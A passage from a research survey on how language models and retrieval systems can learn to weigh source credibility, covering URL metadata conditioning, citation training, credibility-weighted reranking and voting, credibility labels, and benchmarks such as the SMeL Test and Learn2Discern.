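Developers can also steer the finished model by putting a web address in the prompt. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with 4chan's address. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model less likely to produce toxic text. The address doesn't have to be real, and Gao and colleagues used the invented "factquizmaster.com" for one set of questions.

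Steering works because the model predicts what would probably appear on a site with the given address, and a trivia site mostly contains correct answers. This resembles the truthful persona that Joshi and colleagues proposed, except that the prompt specifies the kind of author instead of leaving the model to infer it. The higher scores suggest that the model had already learned some of the answers and gave them more readily when the prompt included a suitable address. They don't show which of two conflicting sources the model would rely on.

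Steering by address is also insecure because anyone who can add text to the prompt can add a false address. Castillo and colleagues tackle a related weakness by giving their model a separate input for control signals, which ordinary text cannot change. However, these signals describe the content of the upcoming text, not its source.

### What the label contributes

Gao and colleagues tested whether the meaning of an address matters by replacing each one with a random string, so that every page from Wikipedia might carry the label "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average score was again 56.7%. Using short topic descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%, and keeping only the end of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2%.

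The main benefit therefore seems to come from grouping similar documents, whether or not the groups have meaningful names. Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may learn more from the groups it identifies as useful, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggested, or it may simply better organize what it learns, without distinguishing good groups from bad ones.

Despite this result, a model might still be able to learn a site's reputation. It can learn what a label implies from the documents that carry it, even if the label is a random string, as in the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. But only a real name lets the model connect those documents with what other people write about the site. For example, a newspaper's description of The Onion as satirical could help a model interpret pages labelled "theonion.com", but not pages labelled with a random code.

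### When the prompt gives few clues

Labels can also make a model worse at recognizing unlabelled text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages so that they knew which rules had produced each sentence. Each sentence came from one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices between two sets of rules. During training, half the sentences had labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices, and the other half had no labels.

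The team then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it could complete the sentence grammatically.

| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Detailed labels ruined performance on the shortest prompts but changed it only slightly on longer ones, often for the better. In the Wikipedia and Reddit formula, labels make it easier to learn how each source continues a text but leave the model worse at guessing the source. Linear probes supported this explanation. On five-symbol prompts, probes applied to the activations of models trained with three or five labels identified the grammar no better than chance. The average error in predicting the next symbol, the usual measure of training progress, was nearly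 identical for all the models, so a developer who watched only that number would miss the problem.

If the same thing happens with real text, a model trained with web addresses could be worse at noticing that a single unsigned sentence reads like a joke. Nobody appears to have tested this, but Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a milder version of the pattern on ordinary benchmarks. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages and labelled 90% of the pages. When the prompt contained five worked examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for an ordinary model. With no examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%.

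Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's two-stage schedule and found no improvement over ordinary training. They suggest that different data, models and test software may explain why their result differs from MeCo's. Their own schedule, which mixed labelled and unlabelled pages throughout, did reproduce the basic benefit of including addresses.

### Finer labels

In the same study, scores for educational quality and broad labels for topic and format did not speed up training, although the topic labels were useful for steering. In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) attributed this failure to labels that were too coarse. The quality score, for example, had only three levels because the dataset left out pages with lower scores. They then tried more precise scores and free-form descriptions of topic and format.

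| Label in front of each document | Average on nine benchmarks | Tokens needed to match ordinary training on 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 100 billion |
| Web address | 47.7% | 60 billion |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% | No saving |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3% | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | No saving |
| Topic and format, free-form | 47.3% | 80 billion |

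Combining addresses with precise quality scores gave a faster start but no lasting benefit. When addresses were split into parts, the site's name alone gave 47.2%, and the rest of the address, which often describes the page's topic, gave 46.9%. Some of the benefit of an address therefore does not depend on who published the page.

Probes showed that models trained with addresses carried more information in their activations about a document's author and quality. Quality was another program's estimate of how educational a page is. Like the filters that developers use to select training data, this estimate does not measure accuracy, which limits the finding's relevance to judging sources.

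*Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model, with 196 billion parameters, whose developers labelled each training example with its content type, language, domain and source.

### Naming the document behind a fact

A model that could name the document behind an answer would let the user judge the source. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a model with 1.1 billion parameters to do this. They wrote 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people and gave each an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". After training the model on all the documents, they used questions about half of the documents to teach it to answer and cite identifiers, then tested it on questions about the other half.

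When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model mostly failed to cite the right document. With the identifier at the end, the model had learned to produce it after a whole document rather than after a single fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better, and the model cited the right document for 47.3% of its correct answers. But this added about 80% more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another approach left the identifier at the end and had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it, which makes every answer longer.

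In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to real documents from Wikipedia, scientific papers and a general web crawl, using titles as identifiers. They added machine-written exercises, some asking what a named document contained and others asking which document supported a fact. In models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, these exercises raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with just putting the title at the end of each document.

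Both studies checked whether the cited document supports the answer, but not whether the document is correct. They also simplified the problem of copies. Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in exactly one document, and Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates before training. Copies are common on the web, so a citation to one page would not show how many independent sources a claim has.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by giving identifiers only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. But their system requires the model to choose from a fixed list of identifiers, so if only Wikipedia articles were on the list, the model might cite one for something it had learned from a forum. To avoid this, the model would need an option to cite no source.

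### Testing belief

Almost all of these studies measured training speed, benchmark scores, steering or citations. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) came closest to testing belief. They trained models on news articles with or without labels for web address, country and continent, then tested them on 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They asked each question twice, naming a different country before it each time, and measured how often the model's preference moved to the right answer both times.

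Models trained with labels did so in 7.78% of cases at 1 billion parameters, compared with 6.04% for models trained without them. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 24.13% and 21.36%. Both models in each pair received the same prompts, so the difference must come from training. However, the team trained only one model of each kind, and another run might give a different gap. Tripling the model's size raised the rate far more than adding labels did.

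The test shows that labels can help a model keep competing answers separate. But both answers were correct in their own countries, so the model could do well by learning that the sources give different answers, without learning which source is more reliable. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using the same paired design for publication dates and types of source.

No published study appears to have taken the next step, which would be to train models on conflicting claims and see which ones they believe. A researcher could do it with invented facts, so that no other text gives away the answers:

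1. **Give the sites a track record.** Two groups of invented websites make claims that each have two possible values. One group is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Separate documents without labels confirm the correct values.
2. **Add new conflicts.** For a new set of facts, one site from each group gives a different value, in the same style and the same number of times. No other document settles the matter.
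3. **Vary only the labels.** One model trains with the correct addresses, one with none, and one with addresses shuffled at random. All three finish with a cooldown.
4. **Ask without naming a source.** The researcher records how much probability each model gives to the more reliable site's value.

The likelihood ratios are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the reliable sites and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the others. If both values were initially equally likely, the odds favor the reliable site's value by 9/1.5, or 6 to 1, so a well-calibrated model would give it a probability of about 86%. The models trained with no addresses or shuffled ones should stay near 50%. If the correctly labelled model also stayed near 50% but gave each site's value when the prompt included that site's address, it would have learned to imitate the sites but not to weigh their reliability.

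A second version could add mirrors that copy the less reliable sites until those sites' claims outnumber the confirmations. If the model then favoured those claims, its trust would depend on repetition, as the results of Allen-Zhu and Li suggest it might. The researcher could also make a forum reliable about plumbing and unreliable about medicine, to see whether the model learns one reputation for the whole site. Swapping the addresses between the two groups in another run would rule out a preference for particular names.

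After training, the researcher could use the method from *Whose Facts Win?* to check whether the model also favours claims from the reliable sites when a prompt presents conflicting claims and names their sources. It would also be worth repeating the questions after training the model further into a chatbot, since Gao and colleagues did not study how labels interact with that later training. A university could afford a small version, as Mukherjee and colleagues trained each of their 1-billion-parameter models in about five days on four graphics processors.

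## Training retrieval systems to use credibility

Most companies that build search-based chatbots start with an already trained language model and cannot control its pretraining data. They can still account for credibility when the system ranks pages, combines conflicting answers and writes the model's input, and they can train the model further. All of these steps depend on credibility labels, which are ratings of how much weight each retrieved document should get from the ranking system or the model.

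### Ranking by type of source

A search system typically represents the question and each document as lists of numbers and ranks the documents by cosine similarity, which is higher for texts with related meanings and can't exceed 1. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied this by a reliability prior, a fixed number for each type of source:

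score = similarity × reliability prior

The priors, chosen by hand, ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.40 for user-written pages, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The collection had 120 health documents, including ten that made false or misleading medical claims and closely matched the test questions. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, rescored them and kept the top five.

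The share of the top five documents that matched the question's topic rose from 48% to 72%. This is odd, since a source's type doesn't indicate a document's topic. The relevant documents in this collection probably came mostly from highly rated types, so the gain might disappear where the best answers are in forum threads.

The effect on the misleading documents was much smaller. They held 16 of the 50 top-five places before the change and 14 after it. Every question still had at least one in its top five, and two had more than before. The test was also fairly easy, because Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon assume that a system can identify poor documents from their source type, and they labelled all ten misleading documents as AI-generated or user-written. Misleading documents with falsely upgraded labels were harder to suppress.

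The formula can also rank the only useful page too low. Suppose someone asks whether a small museum has closed. A forum post that reports the closure has a similarity of 0.82, and a wiki page on the museum's history has 0.74. If the priors are 0.5 for forums and 0.8 for wikis, the post scores 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 and the wiki page scores 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.59. The wiki page ranks higher, although only the post has the answer. The post would need a similarity of about 1.18 to tie, which is more than even a perfect match would give it.

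Multiplying relevance by credibility lets a page's credibility make up for its irrelevance, but a reliable page that doesn't address the question is no evidence about the answer. Making the priors more equal would reduce this problem but also remove most of the benefit. On four of the questions, priors that differed by at most 0.25 raised the on-topic share only from 50% to 55%, while the original priors raised it to 80%. A safer design would select pages mainly by relevance and weigh their claims in a later step.

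### Combining answers from different sources

If several conflicting pages get through, the system can choose an answer by weighted vote. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, which retrieves documents from one source at a time and has a language model answer from those alone. A filter replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know". Another program groups answers with the same meaning, and RA-RAG selects the group with the most weight.

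The system estimates each source's reliability without human fact-checkers:

1. Every source starts with the same weight.
2. The system gets each source's answers to a set of test questions and treats the winner of each weighted vote as correct.
3. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out questions on which it had nothing relevant.
4. The source's new weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system repeats the vote until the weights settle.

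In one test, Hwang and colleagues created nine artificial sources, each covering about 60% of the questions. Reliable sources gave correct information 90% of the time, and adversarial ones 10% of the time. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

| Adversaries | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Votes weighted by true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
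| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG matched the ideal weights even when seven of the nine sources were adversaries, because the adversaries rarely agreed with one another. Each one picked one of nine wrong answers at random, whereas sources that repeat the same urban myth would give the same wrong answer.

Mirrors would be even worse. Suppose that two websites are always right and three others are mirrors of a site that is right 60% of the time. The mirrors outvote the accurate sites three to two whenever they disagree, so the system gives the mirrors a reliability of 100% and the accurate sites 60%. In the next round, each mirror has a weight of 4 and each accurate site has a weight of 2, which makes the mistake harder to undo. The truth-discovery method of Dong and colleagues checks for copying to avoid this, but RA-RAG has no such step.

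### How to add up the votes

How reliability is converted into votes can also change which answer wins. Suppose three independent forum posts, each with a 55% chance of being right, support "yes", and one page with a 90% chance supports "no". Adding the probabilities favors "yes" by 1.65 to 0.90. But Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, which is the same as adding their logarithms, so each source's vote should be its log-odds, ln[w/(1 − w)], where w is its chance of being right. Adding the log-odds favors "no" by about 2.20 to 0.60.

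| Weight of each source | Three posts | One page | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1.65 | 0.90 | Posts |
| N × w − 1, with N = 4 sources | 3.6 | 2.6 | Posts |
| N × w − 1, with N = 2 possible answers | 0.3 | 0.8 | Page |
| Log-odds | 0.60 | 2.20 | Page |

If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, the page has an 83% chance of being right, so the first two rules pick the less likely answer. RA-RAG uses N × w − 1. Hwang and colleagues set N to the number of sources because that is the largest number of different answers the sources could give, but note that a developer can use a smaller value. N should be 2 for a yes-or-no question.

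The model should prefer the posts' answer when there are many possible answers. Suppose there are ten, and each source's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. Three independent posters are then unlikely to make the same mistake, so the answer they share has about a 94% chance of being right, even though the better page disagrees. But if two of the posts copied the third, the model should prefer the page's answer, however many possible answers there are.

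Hwang and colleagues also tested their reliability estimates on real sources, using news search results to check claims by two politicians and posts by a breaking-news account on X.

| Source | Claims | Actually true | Estimated reliability | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% |
| Account on X | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% |

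The politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, which had already checked them, so the news results may have included reports of its verdicts. PolitiFact also picks claims that need checking, so these percentages don't describe everything the politicians say. The account on X better shows how the system would handle less famous sources, and the system did worse on it because few other pages had covered its newest posts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for specialized topics. If only one forum user has reported a museum's closure, the system has nothing to compare the report with.

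Querying every source separately also uses many tokens, about 627,000 per question with 1,000 sources. RA-RAG instead works down from the most reliable source until four have supplied relevant answers, which cut usage to about 5,400 tokens and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. However, the system never reaches a low-rated source with the right answer if four higher-rated ones supply relevant answers first.

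### Keeping disagreement visible

A vote normally produces a winner even when the evidence is too weak to settle the question. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, proposed a way to preserve the disagreement without training the model that writes the answer. A smaller model reads each passage and gives points to the candidate answers it supports. If there are M candidates and a passage earns E points in total, then:

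belief in an answer = its points / (E + M)

ignorance = M / (E + M)

Suppose there are two candidate answers and two passages, and each passage gives 8 points to a different answer. For each passage, the belief in its answer is 0.8 and the ignorance is 0.2. The conflict between the passages is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The system adds 60% of this to their joint ignorance of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total uncertainty of about 0.42. It answers directly below 0.35, abstains at 0.65 or above, and describes the disagreement in between, as it would here.

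Under the same formulas, a copy could hide that disagreement. If the system then processes a third passage that is a copy of the first, uncertainty falls to 0.22 and the system presents the first answer as settled. If it processes the copy before the dissenting passage, uncertainty is 0.47 and it still reports the conflict. The copy adds no evidence in either case, and the order of the passages shouldn't matter.

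In tests with ambiguous or contradictory documents, 34.8% of EvidentialRAG's responses contained an unsupported or contradicted statement, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks the quality of retrieved pages. EvidentialRAG also abstained more often (39.2% compared with 25.1%). This could explain part of the improvement but is probably not the main reason, because a setting that reduced abstention to 28.4% also lowered the share of responses with such statements to 32.1%.

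Hossain and colleagues treat all passages as equally reliable. If The Onion and a geological survey disagreed about whether people should eat rocks, their system would calculate the same uncertainty as if two geological surveys disagreed. They suggest adding source credibility in future work.

### Labels and background checks in the model's input

To get a language model to weigh its sources, a developer can put a label such as "high credibility" in front of each document. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models without special training used such labels inconsistently. On news questions where three quarters of the documents were fake, labels raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 23.1% to 40.8%. But on questions that required combining several Wikipedia articles, the labels lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 31.2% to 17.6%. Replacing the three levels (high,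 medium and low) with scores from 0 to 9 reduced accuracy in 12 of 16 comparisons. These models are now several generations old, so current ones may not have the same difficulties.

Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, proposed giving the model a written background check on a source instead of a short label, which can't show why the source is unreliable or on which subjects. The background check covers matters such as who owns and funds the publisher, its political leaning and the fact checks it has failed. It can also include a warning that the publisher is unreliable only on certain subjects, such as healthcare.

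Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 background checks on news outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site that rates them, and had models write new ones. GPT-3.5 recovered 26.1% of the facts in the human-written checks with web search and 22.7% from memory, and contradicted about 6% in both cases. The measure is noisy, since a human-written check compared with itself scored only 84.1%. But the generated checks clearly omitted a lot, including some of the outlets' failed fact checks and funding sources.

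Even these incomplete checks changed the answers. Schlichtkrull had GPT-4 answer questions about controversies and known misinformation from one web page at a time, with and without a check on the page's publisher. Eleven researchers compared the answers. They preferred the version with a check 165 times and the version without one 26 times, and judged the two equal 29 times. They also rated the answers with checks less misleading (1.57 compared with 2.58 on a five-point scale).

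These ratings measure readers' impressions, not whether the answers were correct. When the page came from a source that Schlichtkrull considered trustworthy, readers still preferred the answer with a check, although it no longer gave them a better understanding of the topic. Schlichtkrull suggests that the check gives them confidence in the answer. An inaccurate check could be equally reassuring. GPT-4 also saw only one page at a time, so the experiment didn't test whether background checks help a model choose between conflicting pages.

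### Training a model to follow labels

Because untrained models used labels poorly, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow them. They took about 15,000 examples from existing question-answering and dialogue datasets and used a search program to score how relevant each document or sentence was to the question. They labelled the most relevant text "high" and the rest "medium" or "low". They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and asked it to explain the answer, referring to the labels. Finally, they trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations.

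"Credibility" in this training data therefore meant relevance. The tests used a broader definition that also took account of a document's age and source. If high, medium and low are 3, 2 and 1, the label was:

min(max(relevance − number of time limits exceeded, 1), source reliability)

A highly relevant article from a reliable source is labelled medium instead of high if it is older than the question's time limit. Any document from an unreliable source is labelled low, however relevant or recent.

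Without extra training, Llama 2 7B answered 48.6% of questions about recent events correctly when it received labelled documents. Training on the same questions without labels or explanations raised this to 58.9%, and training with them raised it to 82.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the labels and explanations rather than from extra practice at answering questions. On the news questions where 75% of the documents were fake, the same kind of training raised Mistral 7B from 31.5% to 61.3%.

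In the fake-news test, however, the researchers had generated the fake articles themselves, so they could accurately label those as low in reliability and the real ones as high. The model had to follow these labels, which is easier than working out whether an unfamiliar website is reliable.

Label quality also limited the results of Pan and colleagues. When they marked only the passages that supported the answer as high credibility and all others as low, one model's accuracy on difficult multi-step questions rose from 34.0% to 62.6%. Those labels nearly pointed to the answer, so 62.6% is an upper limit, not a realistic target.

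Pan and colleagues argue against the simpler approach of deleting every document with a low credibility label, because the labels can be wrong. But they compared their trained model reading every document with untrained models reading only the documents that remained. For ChatGPT alone, deleting documents instead of labelling them raised accuracy on recent events from 67.3% to 76.9%, but lowered it on the fake-news questions from 40.8% to 29.1%.

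### Training on conflicting documents

Later work trains models to examine the documents before answering. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, assembled 943 examples, most of them for training and the rest for validation, each with a question and several retrieved documents. The model learned to write its reasoning in three stages:

1. It judges whether each document supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant, and notes the key fact and the type of source.
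2. It classifies the documents as agreeing, complementary, split between opinions, partly outdated or containing misinformation.
3. It writes an answer with citations, or declines because the evidence is insufficient.

The researchers tested four models on 736 new examples, including 128 where the documents couldn't support an answer. The models improved most at declining to answer when they should. Before training, no model scored above 0.429 on an F1 measure of correct refusals, even with detailed instructions. After training, every model scored at least 0.826. The trained models chose correctly between answering and declining in 92.7% to 97.6% of cases, compared with the 82.6% a model would get by always answering.

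Training was less helpful for finding the right answer. On questions with a single correct answer, the trained models gave it more often in only 7 of 12 comparisons, which could easily be chance. They also wrote about ten times as much text as models trained to give only the answer, which makes each response slower and more expensive.

The training data offers little practice in rejecting bad sources, since only 20 of the 943 examples involved misinformation. In the first stage, a joke that clearly recommends eating rocks could count as support for eating them, because "unreliable" isn't one of the options. The model could still identify misinformation in the second stage, but the source label comes from the web address, and Mishra and colleagues say the label is not a credibility ranking. This training is therefore better evidence that a model can learn when to abstain than that it can learn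 which sources to trust.

### Rewards for good sourcing

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train search agents, which are models that run several searches before answering. The model tries different approaches, and training makes those that earned a high reward more likely. The simplest method rewards a final answer that matches the correct one. *SOAR* (2026) points out that this reward can't distinguish an answer based on retrieved evidence from one the model already knew.

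Researchers have added several more detailed rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists an "evidence quality" reward that depends on whether a model can reach the correct answer from the evidence the agent collected. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) combines a reward for the final answer with rewards for thorough reasoning, factual support and links between pieces of evidence. *STAMP* (2026) gives extra credit to the search or page visit that first found verified evidence, whereas earlier methods spread the reward evenly over every step.

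These rewards mostly depend on whether the agent found support for its answer. They can teach some judgment of sources indirectly, because an agent that relies on bad pages will get more answers wrong. But this works only if the training questions often lead to bad pages with wrong answers that the agent couldn't reject from memory. A reward for factual support alone could also encourage the agent to cite the Onion article, since it would support the claim that people should eat rocks.

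A more direct method would train the agent on conflicting documents with independently checked answers and reward it for accurately stating the probability that a claim is true. For example, the penalty could be the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If claims from a certain kind of forum turn out true 60% of the time, an agent that always says 60% has an average penalty of 0.24. An agent that always says 100% has a penalty of 0.40, and one that always says 0% has a penalty of 0.60, so this reward would discourage both blind trust and automatic dismissal.

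### Where the labels come from

Every method that uses credibility depends on someone or something to decide what is credible, and the kind of error tends to vary with who or what decides.

| System | Origin of the rating | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon | Scores set by hand for each source type | Every post on every forum gets the same score |
| Hwang and colleagues | Agreement with other sources | Copies look reliable, and a source that is right alone looks unreliable |
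| Pan and colleagues | Relevance, age and known origin | A relevant page can pass for a reliable one |
| Schlichtkrull | Web pages about the publisher | Descriptions can be missing, biased or wrong |
| Mishra and colleagues | The page's web address | Good and bad pages on one site get the same label |

Schlichtkrull points out that a background check also needs a reliable source, which would need its own background check, and so on. A system has to start from sources the user already trusts, and Wikipedia's editors, for example, don't trust Media Bias/Fact Check. Schlichtkrull also warns that the site's reports may be biased or incomplete, and that models trained on them could inherit those faults.

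The Icelandic service for questions about the European Union faced the same difficulty. Its list of trusted websites came from a doctoral student's fact-checking project that used language models. The project's website was the most-cited site in the web-search answers, and experts flagged 10% of the 84 citations to it. None of the 287 web-search answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of letting an AI provider or public body decide which sources deserve trust, because this can turn into editorial control. They suggest letting users choose which websites a search may use. At the least, a system could show users a source's label and who assigned it, so that they can disagree.

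Many sources have no rating. Media Bias/Fact Check covered 29 of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's experiments with readers, and nine of its reports on them were incomplete or lacked crucial information. Its reports cover media organizations, so they would be little help in assessing an individual forum user.

A missing label should not lower a source's credibility. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown sources a prior of 0.35, below the 0.40 for user-written pages, so a forum post would lose credibility if the system failed to recognize it as one. A better default is the average for similar posts. Suppose that 30% of the people who post about plumbing on a forum are experts, who would make a particular claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The other 70% are guessing and would make the claim with probability 0.3 whether or not it were true. An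 unknown member would then make the claim with probability 0.45 if it were true and 0.24 if it were false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The post should get some weight, but much less than an expert's, which would have a ratio of 8.

Pseudonymous users can build a track record, but a short one is misleading. Under RA-RAG's formula, a user whose only checked post was right has a reliability of 100%, higher than an encyclopedia that was right 95 times out of 100. A developer could correct this by starting every user with ten imaginary posts that match the forum's average accuracy. If 60% of the forum's posts are right, the user with one correct post would score 7 out of 11, or 64%, while a user with 90 correct posts out of 100 would score 96 out of 110, or 87%. The developer would still have to check the posts and keep separate records for different subjects.

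### Curated collections

A service can avoid rating the whole web by answering only from documents that experts have approved. Einarsson and colleagues found that experts flagged a source in only 6% of answers based on the researchers' archive, compared with 35% of those based on web search. The two rates are not directly comparable because the review form let experts flag archive articles only as outdated.

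The archive's main weakness was coverage. Reviewers judged that 48.5% of its answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% for web search. Of the 179 questions reviewed in both versions, 82 were answered only with web search and eight only with the archive. The archive dated from 2011 to 2013, before many of the events that people were debating. It usually failed safely, since 87% of the answers that didn't address the question included a statement that the material was insufficient.

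When the archive did have an answer, it was often better than the one from web search. Reviewers considered 87% of the archive's answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web-search answers that addressed the question. The two sets of answers had similar factual accuracy, at 89% and 85% respectively. This comparison somewhat favors the archive because it leaves out the questions the archive couldn't answer.

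Readers would have had trouble noticing the weak sources in the web-search answers. Among answers with a flagged source, 90% addressed the question, compared with 93% of the others, and the differences in language quality and freedom from invented claims were too small to rule out chance. In their written comments, reviewers most often objected to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports used where an original source was available. Six of the 77 comments on web sources objected to Wikipedia and seven to personal blogs.

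A combined system could try the archive first and search the web only when the archive has no answer. In this study, it would still have searched the web for about half of the questions. Many of those questions concerned recent developments, for which there had been less time to check new claims or build a record for the people making them.

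## Testing whether a system weighs sources well

A developer who adds credibility labels or retrains a model needs to check whether the system now weighs sources better. In August 2025, Ahdritz and Kleiman published an early test of this, the Synthetic Media Literacy Test (SMeL Test). They invented 600 US government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so no model could know about them from training. GPT-4o then wrote documents about them in the style of Encyclopædia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan or a fan fiction site, or as rambling text with no named source. For example, an encyclopedia article gives a disability agency an annual budget of $11 billion, while a short story about a mother hoping for the agency's help puts it at $9.5 billion.

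The test has three tasks, and the instructions for each one tell the model to judge the quality of its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones:

1. **Ignore a dubious source.** Only one document answers the question, and it is a bad one. The model should reply "I don't know".
2. **Resolve a contradiction.** A better and a worse source give slightly different numbers. The model should give the better source's number.
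3. **Filter a summary.** Each of the two sources contains a fact that the other lacks. The model should leave out the worse source's fact.

The table shows how often four of the models failed.

| Model | Repeated a lone 4chan claim | Failed to give Wikipedia's number when Reddit disagreed | Put Reddit's fact in a summary alongside Wikipedia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 26.3% | 72.3% |
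| o4-mini | 95.8% | 3.0% | 72.8% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 3.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 29.3% | 67.3% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose Wikipedia's number over Reddit's, so it could distinguish better sources from worse ones. It still repeated almost every 4chan claim when it had no better source. All the models could correctly identify the more trustworthy sources when asked, but they often didn't apply that judgment. In one case, Gemini wrote while planning a summary that fan fiction is "not a factual source", but its summary still named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

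Some of these failures are less serious than they look. If 4chan posts about an agency's budget are right only 20% of the time, the figure in a post is still far more likely to be correct than any other particular figure. A careful person would report the number and say where it came from, but the test accepted only a bare answer or "I don't know". In the summary task, the facts from Reddit didn't contradict those from Wikipedia, and Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy. It is more worrying that o3 used the fact from fan fiction in 52.5% of summaries when the other source was Wikipedia.

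The scoring also counts excessive caution as an error. In a version of the second task with 413 pairs of real news articles, Gemini failed in 24% of cases, but it answered "I don't know" in 22%, so it rarely gave the wrong source's answer. Document order also affected accuracy. When Wikipedia and Reddit disagreed, putting Wikipedia first made Llama 3.3 70B about 19 percentage points more accurate and GPT-4o about 22 points less accurate.

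### Newer tests of the same skill

AI companies have since released several generations of models, but nobody appears to have published SMeL Test results for the models of 2026. The closest newer test is Learn2Discern, described in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026). It covers 13 models, the newest of which is GPT-5.

The researchers asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that a particular news site had given a figure between one third and three times the true value, and asked again. They used 132 real news sites with outside ratings for reliability. A model that weighs sources should change its answer more when the site is more reliable.

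The models barely took a site's reliability into account. When the same question and the same degree of error were paired with two different sites, the models made the larger change for the more reliable site in only 51% to 52% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. GPT-5 kept an initially correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5, but it was no better at distinguishing sources.

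Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each site before answering again, which let them separate two possible causes. The models often misjudged sites, as their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). They also only partly used their own ratings, which had a correlation of 0.46 with how much they changed their answers. The SMeL Test had mainly exposed the second problem, because few models would fail to distinguish fan fiction from an encyclopedia.

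Two differences in design may explain why this result seems to conflict with *Whose Facts Win?*, in which models had strong and consistent preferences between types of source. *Whose Facts Win?* gave models two claims about invented entities, while Learn2Discern set one claim against an answer the model had already given. In 48% of Learn2Discern's trials the model didn't change its answer, which left less opportunity for the source to have an effect. Learn2Discern also compared only news sites, and models may be able to tell a government agency from a social media user without being able to tell a good newspaper from a bad one.

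Neither test checks whether a model can use the track record of a pseudonymous poster. A November 2026 study, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), offers a way to check this, although it is mainly about how models treat claims about spirits. Guan gave six models the records of two people in an invented village who had forecast the river's level. One had been right 18 times out of 20 and the other 10 times. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a new forecast was to be true.

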